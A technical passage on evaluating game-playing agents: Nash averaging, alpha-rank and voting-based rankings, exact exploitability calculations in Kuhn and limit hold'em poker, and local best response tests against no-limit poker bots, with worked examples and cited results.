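
Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to produce scores that copies can't change. Like Nash clustering, it treats the matrix as a game, here with log-odds as the payoffs, and finds the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium. If pⱼ is the probability of agent j in that equilibrium, agent i's score is its average result against the mixture:

nᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼLᵢⱼ

No agent in the pool can score above zero, because it would then beat the equilibrium. Every agent with positive probability in the equilibrium scores exactly zero.

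In the three-agent cycle, each agent has probability 1/3 and scores zero. With the second copy of C, the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for each copy. A's score is

4.6 × 1/3 − 4.6 × 1/6 − 4.6 × 1/6 = 0

B loses 4.6 × 1/3 to A and gains the same amount from the two copies together, and each copy gains from A what it loses to B. All four agents score zero, so adding the copy made no difference.

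Balduzzi and colleagues prove three properties of the method:

- **Uniqueness.** Any mixture of two equilibria of this game is also an equilibrium, and entropy has a single maximum on such a set, so there is only one answer.
- **Invariance to copies.** The equilibria of the larger game are those of the original with C's probability divided between the copies in any proportion. Maximum entropy selects the equal split, and every agent keeps its score.
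- **Agreement with ratings.** If the cyclic part is zero, the equilibrium contains only the agent or agents with the highest rating. Everyone else's score is its rating minus the highest rating, so the order is the usual one.

The absence of cycles doesn't guarantee that the Nash average agrees with ratings. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games and C in 60%, and B beats C in 60%. The head-to-head results give the order A, B, C. But the equilibrium consists of A alone, so the Nash average scores B and C only by their results against A. B scores −2.2 and C scores −0.4, which ranks C above B even though B usually beats C.

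### Errors, ties and the choice of pool

If every entry in a measured matrix is within ε of its true value, an agent can gain at most ε against the measured equilibrium in the true game. The agents' scores, however, can change by much more than ε. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a small change in one result moves an agent from joint first to last. Suppose A beats B by 1.5 in log-odds, B beats C by 1.5, and A and C are almost equal. If C is very slightly better than A, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If A is very slightly better than C, A beats both other agents, the equilibrium is A alone, and B's score falls to −1.5. A and C would have to play about 40,000 games to distinguish a true win rate of 50.5% from 50% with a margin of two standard errors.

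False cycles appear in real tournaments too. *Game Arena* (2026) analyses language models' results in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. The full data contain no cycles, and Elo, voting methods and game-theoretic ratings all give the same order. But random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each. A tester with only 1,000 games could therefore see a tie at the top that more games would resolve. A sensible precaution is to recompute the Nash average on many resampled versions of the data and report how often each agent comes first.

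Ties are also common when the data are exact, because every agent in the equilibrium has the same score. The probabilities don't break the tie usefully. In a three-way cycle, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the payoff is win rate minus loss rate, the Go programs' probabilities are 62.5% for the position-judging AlphaGo, 12.5% for the move-suggesting version and 25% for Zen. The position-judging version gets the most weight because the move-suggesting version beats Zen by so much. The probabilities also depend on the payoff scale. A perfect record has infinite log-odds, so a tester who uses log-odds must cap it, and a cap at 99% changes the probabilities to 79%, 7% and 14%.

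Finally, the result depends on which agents are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues also apply Nash averaging to agents and tasks, where one player chooses an agent and the other chooses a task on which agents do badly. Lanctot and colleagues used this version to compare eight learning programs on 54 Atari video games. Four programs tied for first place, and only four games received any weight. After they added a human player and a program that moves at random, one of the four leaders dropped out of the tie, the human joined it, and only one of the original four games kept any weight. Yet one program, Rainbow, beat each of the others on more games than it lost, both before and after the change.

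Balduzzi and colleagues consider this concentration on hard tasks useful because adding easy tasks can't inflate a score. They also call Nash "a harsh master" and accept that users may have good reasons to prefer their own weights. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method discards more than 90% of the data. This objection is strong if the aim is to measure typical performance, but weaker if the aim is to find the conditions in which an agent fails. An unstable choice of conditions is a problem in either case.

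### Alpha-rank

Nash averaging applies to two-player zero-sum games. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) developed α-Rank, which also handles games with more players and games where the players' interests partly coincide. They argue that learning processes often cycle without reaching an equilibrium, so a ranking should reflect which strategies such a process spends its time on.

For a symmetric two-player game, alpha-rank imagines a population of m individuals that all use the same strategy. Occasionally one of them switches to another strategy at random. Individuals then compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever does better, until the new strategy has either taken over or died out. The chance that it takes over is

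ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

where Δ is the newcomer's payoff minus the resident's, and α sets how strongly individuals favour the better strategy. If Δ is zero, the chance is 1/m. Suppose everyone in a population of 50 plays rock, with α at 0.1. A single paper player wins 1 and its opponent loses 1, so Δ is 2 and paper takes over with probability 0.18, nine times the neutral chance of 0.02. For a single scissors player, the probability is about one in 100,000.

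These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next strategy depends only on the current one. In the long run, the population spends a fixed share of its time on each strategy, and alpha-rank orders strategies by these shares. In rock-paper-scissors, each share is 1/3. *α^α-Rank* (2019) explains that when α is large, a worse strategy almost never replaces a better one. The population therefore ends up in a group of strategies that it can't leave by switching to a strategy that beats its current one.

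A large α also removes the size of each win from the calculation. The two AlphaGo versions and Zen would each get 1/3, however lopsided their results. Copies of an agent can still affect the ranking. In the example with two copies of C, a population of A players can lose to either copy, so the population switches away from A twice as fast as from B. The shares are 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for each copy, so B ranks first, as it does under Elo.

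Alpha-rank's main advantage is in games with more than two players. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of combinations of strategies, while computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is believed to be intractable. The advantage largely disappears in two-player zero-sum games, because linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) also handles more than two players. It replaces the Nash equilibrium with a more general equilibrium in which the players' choices may be correlated, and its ratings are still unique and still unaffected by adding copies of a strategy.

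### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election, with agents as the candidates and each task or game as a voter that ranks them. Their introductory example has three agents competing in five events:

| Agent | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Event 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 2nd |

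C finishes ahead of A in three of five events, and ahead of B in three of five. Elo still gives A and C the same rating, because A's 4–1 record against B brings its total to six pairwise wins, the same as C's.

A maximal lottery avoids this mistake. For each pair of agents, the margin of x over y is the number of votes that place x above y minus the number that place y above x. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over the agents whose expected margin against any other such set is at least zero. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are these margins, and in this example it gives C probability 1. To rank all the agents, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation, much as in Nash clustering.

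In a comparison of nine voting methods, only maximal lotteries had all three of the main desired properties. First, an agent that beats every other agent head to head always wins. Second, if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, combining the groups doesn't change it. Third, adding a near-copy of an agent doesn't change which kind of agent wins.

When every pair of agents plays equally often, the vote margins are proportional to win rate minus loss rate, so the lottery solves almost the same game as Nash averaging. The rankings can still differ, because Lanctot and colleagues order the winners by probability instead of by score. In the copied example, each copy of C then ranks below A and B merely because the copies share C's probability:

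| Method | A | B | Each copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | −1.15 | +1.15 | 0 |
| Elo, relative to C | −90 | +90 | 0 |
| Nash average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha-rank with large α | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Maximal lottery, split evenly | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Voting also discards the size of a win. This helps when tasks use different scales, since nobody has to decide how many points in one Atari game equal a point in another. In poker it could hide a serious weakness, because an agent that wins many small pots and loses a few enormous ones would collect more votes than its opponent while losing money. Exploitability depends on the average payoff, so a tester interested in worst cases needs the payoffs.

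### Drone volleyball

In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used Nash averaging to test whether a final stage of training had improved policies for a simulated game between two teams of three drones. Before that stage, the policy learned team tactics while its basic flying and hitting skills stayed fixed. The final stage trained the tactics and skills together.

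The final policy beat the earlier one in 71.5% of games. A head-to-head result can mislead when there are cycles, so the researchers also built a common opponent. They picked ten policies at random from all those they had trained, including policies from rival methods, and played every pair against each other. The common opponent was the equilibrium mixture, which used three of the ten policies with probabilities of 0.37, 0.07 and 0.56. The earlier policy won 31.4% of games against this mixture, and the final one won 47.6%.

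This is better evidence of progress than the head-to-head result alone, because the mixture doesn't lose on average to any of the ten policies. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 47.6% as performance close to the equilibrium of the sampled set. That interpretation needs care, because an average near 50% can combine heavy losses to one member of the mixture with easy wins over another. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium mixture, even though it is as exploitable as a player can be. Reporting the policy's worst result against each of the ten would also have been useful.

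### Opponents outside the pool

Even a perfectly measured Nash average covers only the agents in the matrix. Nobody in the pool can beat the equilibrium mixture on average, but an outsider may beat it easily, and may beat its members one by one. Methods that train against a growing pool deal with this by looking for such outsiders and adding them. Until someone finds one, the score gives no sign that it exists. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate seats:

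- A averages +0.8 against B and +0.6 against C, so the equilibrium is A alone, and the Nash averages are 0 for A, −0.8 for B and −0.6 for C.
- D, an opponent outside the pool, beats A in every game.
- A's exploitability is therefore 1, the maximum, while its Nash average is still 0, the best in the pool.

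## Computing exploitability exactly

In a small enough game, a computer can find the exact best response to a policy among all possible opponents, including those missing from any payoff matrix. The calculation needs the rules of the game and the policy's action probabilities at every information state. It uses no sampled games or training, so the only error is rounding.

A computer can find the best response by settling its choices one information state at a time, starting from the end of the game. It doesn't need to try every opponent, which would be infeasible even in toy games. Leduc poker has six cards, two rounds of betting and 288 information states, yet *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that it has more than 10^86 deterministic strategies.

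### Working backwards

Suppose the policy under test plays as Player 2. Player 1 then faces a one-player problem. Hidden information makes it difficult, because Player 1 can't choose a different action for each card the opponent might hold. The calculation must therefore average each action's value over all those cards, weighted by how likely each one is.

The weight of a possible situation h is its reach probability:

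p(h) = (probability of the deal) × (probability that the policy takes the actions leading to h)

This leaves out player 1's own actions, which are the same in every situation that player 1 can't tell apart and so don't affect the comparison. The calculation has three steps:

1. Carry the weights forward from the start of the game. Each time the policy acts, multiply the weight of each hidden card by the probability that the policy takes that action with that card.
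2. At each possible end of the game, multiply the payoff by the weight, and add up the results for all the situations that player 1 can't tell apart.
3. Work back to the start. Where chance or the policy acts, add up the values of the branches. Where player 1 acts, keep the action with the highest value.

The value at the start of the game is the best response's average payoff, and the actions kept during the calculation make up the best response. Repeating the calculation for the other player gives the second term of NashConv.

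### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Player 1 checks or bets one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds. If player 1 checks, player 2 either checks, which ends the hand, or bets, and then player 1 calls or folds. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins two chips after a called bet and one chip otherwise. A player who folds loses one chip.

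Take a second player who calls every bet and checks after a check. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. A king wins two chips by betting in both of its deals, so the value of betting is 2 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/6 = 2/3. The other values follow in the same way:

| Player 1's card | Value of checking | Value of betting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/3 | −2/3 | Check |
| Queen | 0 | 0 | Either |
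| King | +1/3 | +2/3 | Bet |

The best response earns −1/3 + 0 + 2/3 = 1/3 of a chip per hand. The game value to player 1 is −1/18, so player 2 does 1/3 + 1/18 = 7/18 of a chip per hand worse than it would with optimal play.

Two more best-response calculations confirm that the game's value to player 1 is −1/18. Suppose player 2 bets after a check with every king and a third of its jacks, and calls a bet with every king and a third of its queens. Player 1's best response then averages −1/18, so player 1 can't guarantee more than that. Now suppose player 1 always checks, then calls a bet with every king and a third of its queens. Player 2's best response averages +1/18, so player 1 never does worse than −1/18 on average.

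The always-call policy acts in the same way with every card, so its actions reveal nothing and the weights never change. They do change if player 2 follows the equilibrium policy but bluffs with half of its jacks instead of a third. Player 1 holds a queen, checks and sees a bet. The king now has weight 1/6, and the jack has weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12:

- Calling is worth −2 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/12 = −1/6.
- Folding is worth −1 × 1/6 − 1 × 1/12 = −1/4.

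Calling is better. If player 2 bluffed with a third of its jacks, calling and folding would both be worth −2/9, and player 1 would have nothing to exploit. Against the extra bluffs, player 1's full best response averages zero, so player 2 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand by bluffing too often.

### A best response in limit hold'em

Texas hold'em gives each player two private cards and deals five public cards between rounds of betting. Heads-up limit hold'em is the version with two players and fixed bet sizes. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, count 9.17 × 10^17 game states in it, so a computer that examined three billion a second would need about ten years to visit them all. They reduced this to about a day with four changes:

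- Their program walks through a tree of public events, which contains only what both players can see. At each point it handles all of a player's possible hands together, up to 1,326 of them, so it can look up the tested policy's probabilities once and reuse them for every hand the best response might hold. They estimate that this made the program about 110 times faster.
- At the end of a hand, comparing every pair of hands would be slow. The program sorts the hands by strength and keeps running totals of the weaker and stronger ones, with a correction for hands that share a card. This is 7.7 times faster.
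- Many deals differ only in their suits. Examining one deal from each equivalent set makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.
- After the first round of betting, the game splits into 24,570 parts that different processors can handle separately. The whole calculation takes 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, or mBB/h. A strategy that always folds has an exploitability of 750 mBB/h, because it loses a whole big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. Exploitability is 1,163 mBB/h for always calling and 3,698 mBB/h for always raising. For comparison, a strong human player aims to win at least 50 mBB/h.

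Johanson and colleagues then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300 mBB/h. Hyperborean.IRO lost to it by about 3 mBB/h but was less than half as exploitable, at 135. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mBB/h, although a best response would have beaten PULPO by 399. PULPO won the event for the largest total winnings against the field. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent without complete knowledge of a program's strategy would be unlikely to win the full amount.

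### The near-solution of limit hold'em

Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that their program Cepheus had essentially solved limit hold'em, a game with 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. Cepheus learned by playing itself with CFR+, a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). At each information state, CFR keeps a running total for each action of how much better the player would have done by taking it. It then chooses each action that has a positive total with probability proportional to that total. In the original method, an action with a very negative total may take many rounds to be chosen again. CFR+ never lets a total fall below zero, so it can choose an action again as soon as the action proves useful.

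The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, using 900 core-years and 10.9 terabytes of disk space. An exact best-response calculation then gave an exploitability of 0.986 mBB/h for the final policy.

The word "essentially" refers to a statistical threshold of 1 mBB/h. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime would have a standard error of about 0.64 mBB/h. Even a perfect exploiter who won 1 mBB/h on average would therefore finish behind in roughly one lifetime in 20.

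The same calculation shows that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mBB/h. As in Kuhn poker, each seat's best response bounds the game value from one side, and the gap between the two bounds is NashConv.

Bowling and colleagues also matched older programs against Cepheus:

| Program | Exploitability (mBB/h) | Average loss to Cepheus (mBB/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
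| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 was almost twice as exploitable as Polaris 2008, but it lost slightly less to Cepheus, a nearly perfect opponent, so even a million pairs of games did not reveal the problem. Hyperborean's designers had solved a simplified game in separate pieces, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case.

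### Exact figures for learned policies

Limit hold'em needs a cluster of computers, while Leduc poker is too small to be a good test for neural networks. A network can do well in Leduc by learning precise probabilities for a few hundred information states that keep recurring. In a large game, it must play well in states that it has never met. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote fast exact calculations for five games of intermediate size:

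| Game | Information states | Game states |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 15.7 million | 236 million |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion |

A player who tries to move onto an occupied cell loses the turn in the abrupt versions but chooses again in the ordinary versions.

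The calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. OpenSpiel's general routine ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes available. The faster program stores each policy as a list of numbers, one for each sequence of that player's own actions and observations. Each number is the product of the policy's probabilities along the sequence. If x and y are the two players' lists and A holds the payoffs, weighted by chance, then

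u(π₁, π₂) = xᵀAy

With y fixed, the program computes Ay, which contains the weighted payoffs that the tree walk would collect. It then works backwards to find the x that earns the most. This form is about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. The program generates the entries of A as needed instead of storing them.

Rudolph and colleagues used the program to compare seven learning algorithms. PPO, PPG and MMD are policy-gradient methods, in which a network plays against itself and gradually makes successful actions more likely, with a bonus for remaining random. NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER adapt game-theoretic methods whose original forms provably converge to an equilibrium. NFSP learns a best response to the average of its past play, PSRO trains against a growing population of opponents, and ESCHER is based on CFR. R-NaD is a policy-gradient method designed for games with hidden information.

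They first tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, with three random seeds per setting, totaling 5,250 runs. To remove the luck in picking the best results, they then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps, and the study used more than 345,000 processor-hours.

The game-theoretic algorithms did not outperform the simpler methods, PPO, PPG and MMD, which performed about equally. ESCHER did badly in every game and PSRO in most, though some PSRO runs found an equilibrium in Dark Hex. NFSP and R-NaD matched the simpler methods in a few cases but usually did worse. Head-to-head matches gave similar results. The randomness bonus may explain why earlier studies found the simpler methods weak. A bonus of 0.05 to 0.2 gave the best average results, but popular software libraries set it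 between 0 and 0.01.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have shown that simple methods are better in general. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. Better settings may lie outside the range they searched. The limit of 10 million training steps may matter most, since preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving beyond it. When they gave PSRO up to 20 times as long to train each new opponent, its best results got worse, probably because fewer opponents then fit into the same 10 million steps.

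The study's best learned policies are also still far from equilibrium. In a check against earlier work, MMD's estimated exploitability in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe was about 0.14. A version of CFR that stores every information state in a table got below 0.001 after 512 passes through the same game. The ranking therefore helps researchers choose an algorithm for games too large for a table, but it doesn't show that policy-gradient methods produce nearly unexploitable policies.

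### Exact results from 2026

The follow-up work refines this finding more than it disputes it. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) report that their method's exact exploitability is more than 15% below that of tuned policy-gradient methods in mid-sized games. PPO estimates an action's value partly from what happened later in the game, which depends on later random choices. In games with hidden information, those choices must stay random, so the noise doesn't disappear as training progresses. Fan and Farina's method averages over the possible later actions instead of relying on the ones that were taken. The listed baselines are versions of PPO, PPG and MMD, so the result doesn't test the comparison with game-theoretic algorithms. The result also isn't fully independent of the earlier study, because Farina worked on both.

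Holeček and Lisý accept that well-tuned policy-gradient methods reach excellent policies when simulating games takes little compute. They also point out that MMD is proven to converge only to an equilibrium in which players still make some errors, so its exploitability stays above zero however long it trains. R-NaD is proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm that is ahead after 10 million steps may therefore not end up with the lowest exploitability.

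Exact calculation can also show which part of a program causes a weakness. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a language model to write search programs, then measured their exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a small Liar's Dice. Adding a component that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from its actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. This is probably because a worst-case opponent can choose its actions to make these guesses wrong.

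### Common mistakes

The calculation can go wrong if the best response uses hidden information, which happens when a program picks the best action in each game state instead of each information state. Against the always-call policy in Kuhn poker, an opponent who saw both cards would bet a queen against a jack but check it against a king, and would win 1/2 of a chip a hand instead of 1/3. Against the equilibrium policy, the same opponent would win 1/3 instead of losing 1/18. The faulty program would therefore give an exploitability of 7/18 a hand for a second-seat policy whose true exploitability is zero. The figure is still an upper bound, because extra information can't hurt the opponent, but it may be far too high.

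Measuring a policy's exploitability inside a simplified game underestimates its exploitability in the full game. Before Cepheus, most strong limit hold'em programs solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands together. An opponent in that game must also play all the hands in a group alike, so it cannot exploit any weakness that depends on telling them apart. Johanson and colleagues followed two policies as they trained in simplified games. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, while exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. They compare this to overfitting, where a model improves on its training data while getting worse on new data.

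A simplified game can still be useful for training if researchers measure exploitability in the full game. Hyperborean 2011 and CFR-BR used the same simplified game, but Hyperborean searched for an equilibrium within it, while CFR-BR searched for the policy with the lowest exploitability in the full game. Hyperborean's exploitability in the full game was 106.0 mBB/h, and CFR-BR's was 37.1 mBB/h.

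Treating suits as interchangeable is safe only if the policy does too. A neural network may act differently with the ace of hearts and the ace of spades in otherwise identical situations. Evaluating only one of these cases would then measure the exploitability of a different policy from the one used in play.

Replacing random choices with the most likely action has a similar effect. If player 2's equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker always took its most likely action, it would never bluff with a jack or call with a queen. Player 1 could then win 1/6 of a chip per hand, and player 2's loss relative to equilibrium would rise from zero to 2/9 of a chip.

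CFR and several related methods produce a policy by averaging many earlier ones, and this average must also be computed carefully. Suppose player 1 tosses a coin before each hand to choose between two policies. With a queen, the first policy checks and then calls any bet. The second always bets, though it is defined to fold to a bet after checking. A player who has checked a queen must be following the first policy, so it always calls. Averaging the two policies' probabilities at that point would wrongly make it call only half the time.

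Testing the program on policies with known exploitability catches many of these errors. Johanson and colleagues compared their figure for a policy that always raises with an independent calculation from a poker forum. The test also shows whether a program reports exploitability or NashConv. Rudolph and colleagues halve the sum in their definition, but the formula in their software's description does not.

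### Where exact calculation stops

The calculation needs the policy's probabilities at every information state, so it can be impractical for slow programs even when the game is manageable. Bowling and colleagues give no exploitability for PsOpti4, an early limit hold'em program, because the program takes too long to act. Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information states after merging equivalent suits. A neural network that evaluated a million of them a second would need about 160 days to evaluate them all, and a program that searches before each move would take far longer.

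In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the game has about 10^160 decision points. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) gives a way to count them without visiting each one, but there is no comparable shortcut for finding a best response. Timbers and colleagues describe the exact calculation as barely feasible for limit hold'em and intractable for no-limit.

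Researchers can still measure a method's exploitability exactly on a smaller version of the game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) uses no-limit flop hold'em, which ends after the second round of betting. The result is evidence about the method, but it doesn't bound the exploitability of a policy for the full game. For full no-limit hold'em, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) replaces the exact best response with a faster approximation, which can give only a lower bound on exploitability.

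## Local best response in poker

Nobody can compute an exact best response in full no-limit hold'em, so *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a simpler opponent, local best response (LBR), which looks only one action ahead. LBR won thousands of mBB/h from programs that had done well in competitions. It has lost to some later programs, so their exploitability remains unknown.

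### Choosing an action

LBR keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 private hands that the tested program, or bot, might hold. Poker players call this set of probabilities a range. LBR's own two cards rule out some hands, so it starts with 1,225 equally likely ones. Public cards rule out more as they appear.

Each time the bot acts, LBR updates the bot's range by Bayes' rule. As in an exact best-response calculation, it multiplies each hand's weight by the probability that the bot would take that action with that hand, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose the bot has a strong hand 25% of the time, and bets with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones. After a bet, strong hands have weight 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and weak hands have weight 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the chance of a strong hand rises from 25% to 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. The range is exact because LBR takes the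 action probabilities from the bot's own policy.

LBR then estimates what each of its possible actions is worth. It assumes that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand, except that the bot may fold immediately after a bet. Under this assumption, only the chance of having the better hand at the end matters. LBR computes that chance by going through every possible set of remaining public cards. Folding counts as zero. If the pot holds P chips, LBR must add c chips to call, and its chance of winning is w, then

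U(call) = w × P − (1 − w) × c

For a bet of a chips on top of the call,

U(bet) = f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

Here f is the probability that the bot folds, and w′ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands the bot doesn't fold. Usually w′ is lower than w, because the bot tends to fold its weaker hands.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips and LBR has nothing to call. Its chance of winning is 45% overall, but only 30% if the bot calls a bet of 100.

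- Checking is worth 0.45 × 100 = 45.
- If the bot folds 40% of the time, betting is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 40 − 6 = 34.
- If the bot folds 60% of the time, betting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 60 − 4 = 56.

LBR checks in the first case and bets in the second. The two actions are equally good if the bot folds exactly half the time. The bet loses 10 chips on average when the bot calls, so all of its value comes from folds.

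LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero. On its next turn it repeats the calculation with the updated range, so it may bet again even though its earlier estimate assumed no more betting.

### Why the result is a lower bound

The test is valid even if LBR's estimates are badly wrong, because the result is the number of chips LBR actually wins over many hands. LBR doesn't see the bot's cards. It uses only its own cards, the public cards, the betting and the bot's policy, all of which a best response may also use. A best response would therefore win at least as much on average, so LBR's average winnings over both seats are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, apart from sampling error. This also holds for any version of LBR that looks further ahead or makes better estimates.

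Some bots randomise how they interpret an unfamiliar bet, so a tester can only estimate their action probabilities by querying them repeatedly. The bound still holds if the bot makes a new random draw when it acts. If it reused a draw from those queries, LBR would be using information that a real opponent couldn't have.

The slowest part of LBR is finding out what the bot would do with every possible hand after every bet that LBR considers. With n bet sizes, this can take 1,326n + 1 times as long as an ordinary match. Bots that solve the end of a hand during play compute their action probabilities for all possible hands at once, which reduces the factor to about n + 1. On Lisý and Bowling's cluster, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour if LBR could only fold or call, and generally up to eight hours if it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

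### Four competition bots

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the University of Alberta's 2013 and 2014 entries, both named Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They also approached the 2016 winner's author, who could not take part in time. The top three programs in 2016 beat one another by at most 24 mBB/h.

For each setting, LBR and the bot played 50,000 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time to reduce the effect of luck. LBR's choice of bets varied between settings. The largest set had 55 sizes, from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus an all-in bet of every remaining chip. In some settings LBR could only check or call during the first two of the four betting rounds. Its average winnings, in mBB/h, were:

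| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bets, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

The 95% margins of error range from 47 to 152. Every figure is a lower bound, so the largest in each column is the most informative. The lowest of these is Act1's 3,302, which is still at least 3,180 after subtracting the margin of error. LBR could therefore win more than four times as much from each of these programs as from a bot that folded every hand, which would lose 750.

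Act1 lost the least to LBR, but Lisý and Bowling report that Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the two as statistically indistinguishable in head-to-head play. Either way, the match result didn't show that LBR could win about 700 mBB/h more from Slumbot than from Act1. The LBR figures don't prove that Act1 is less exploitable, however, because a better exploiter might win more from it.

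Human experts may find much less of this weakness than LBR does. In 2015, professionals beat Claudico, a program built in a similar way, by 91 mBB/h, a margin that poker players considered huge. These studies report no LBR result for Claudico, so the comparison is loose, but LBR has a great advantage over humans because it uses the bot's exact probabilities.

### Grouped cards and missing bets

Like most strong limit hold'em programs before Cepheus, these bots play the solution of a simplified game. Card abstraction groups similar hands together. Bet abstraction leaves out most bet sizes, so the bot has to translate an omitted size into one that the simplified game includes. Together, the two abstractions reduce about 10^160 situations to about 10^14.

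Translation can create a weakness even if the bot plays perfectly against the bets it knows. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, and the bot folds half its hands to a bet of 100. An opponent who bluffs with a hopeless hand wins 100 half the time and loses 100 half the time, so the bluff earns nothing on average. If the bot treats a bet of 60 as a bet of 100 and still folds half its hands, the bluff earns

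0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20

Lisý and Bowling separated the two kinds of error by controlling which bets LBR could make. If LBR uses only bets from the bot's simplified game, the bot never has to translate them. With this restriction, LBR won 4,743 mBB/h from Hyperborean 2013 and 4,789 from Hyperborean 2014. Switching to the 56 bet sizes added about 300 mBB/h against the 2013 version and nothing against the 2014 version. Most of the weakness that LBR found must therefore come from card abstraction, since the programs had nearly solved their simplified games.

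A fifth bot had the opposite design, which distinguished every hand but allowed only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Even with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of the competition's 200, its strategy took almost two terabytes of memory and about 14 processor-years to compute. Using the 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403 mBB/h from this bot. With just seven options (fold, call, the minimum bet, bets of two, four or eight times the pot, and all-in), it still won 1,849. Randomising the translation only reduced LBR's winnings with the 56 bet sizes to 1,981.

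*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) attributes the exploitability of abstraction-based poker programs in general to translation. The fifth bot's results support this view, but the Hyperborean results do not, because LBR won heavily from both versions without making them translate anything. A more plausible explanation is that limited memory forces designers to trade one kind of error for the other. Adding detail to an abstraction isn't a reliable solution either. Schmid notes that it can make the resulting policy more exploitable, although larger abstractions tend to play better in practice.

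### How LBR misses weaknesses

LBR can miss large weaknesses because it values each action as if the betting were about to end. The clearest example is a bot that always calls. Its best response waits until all the public cards are visible, then bets all 200 big blinds if its chance of winning is above 50%. This happens in half of all hands, and the bet then wins three times in four, so the average gain is

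½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

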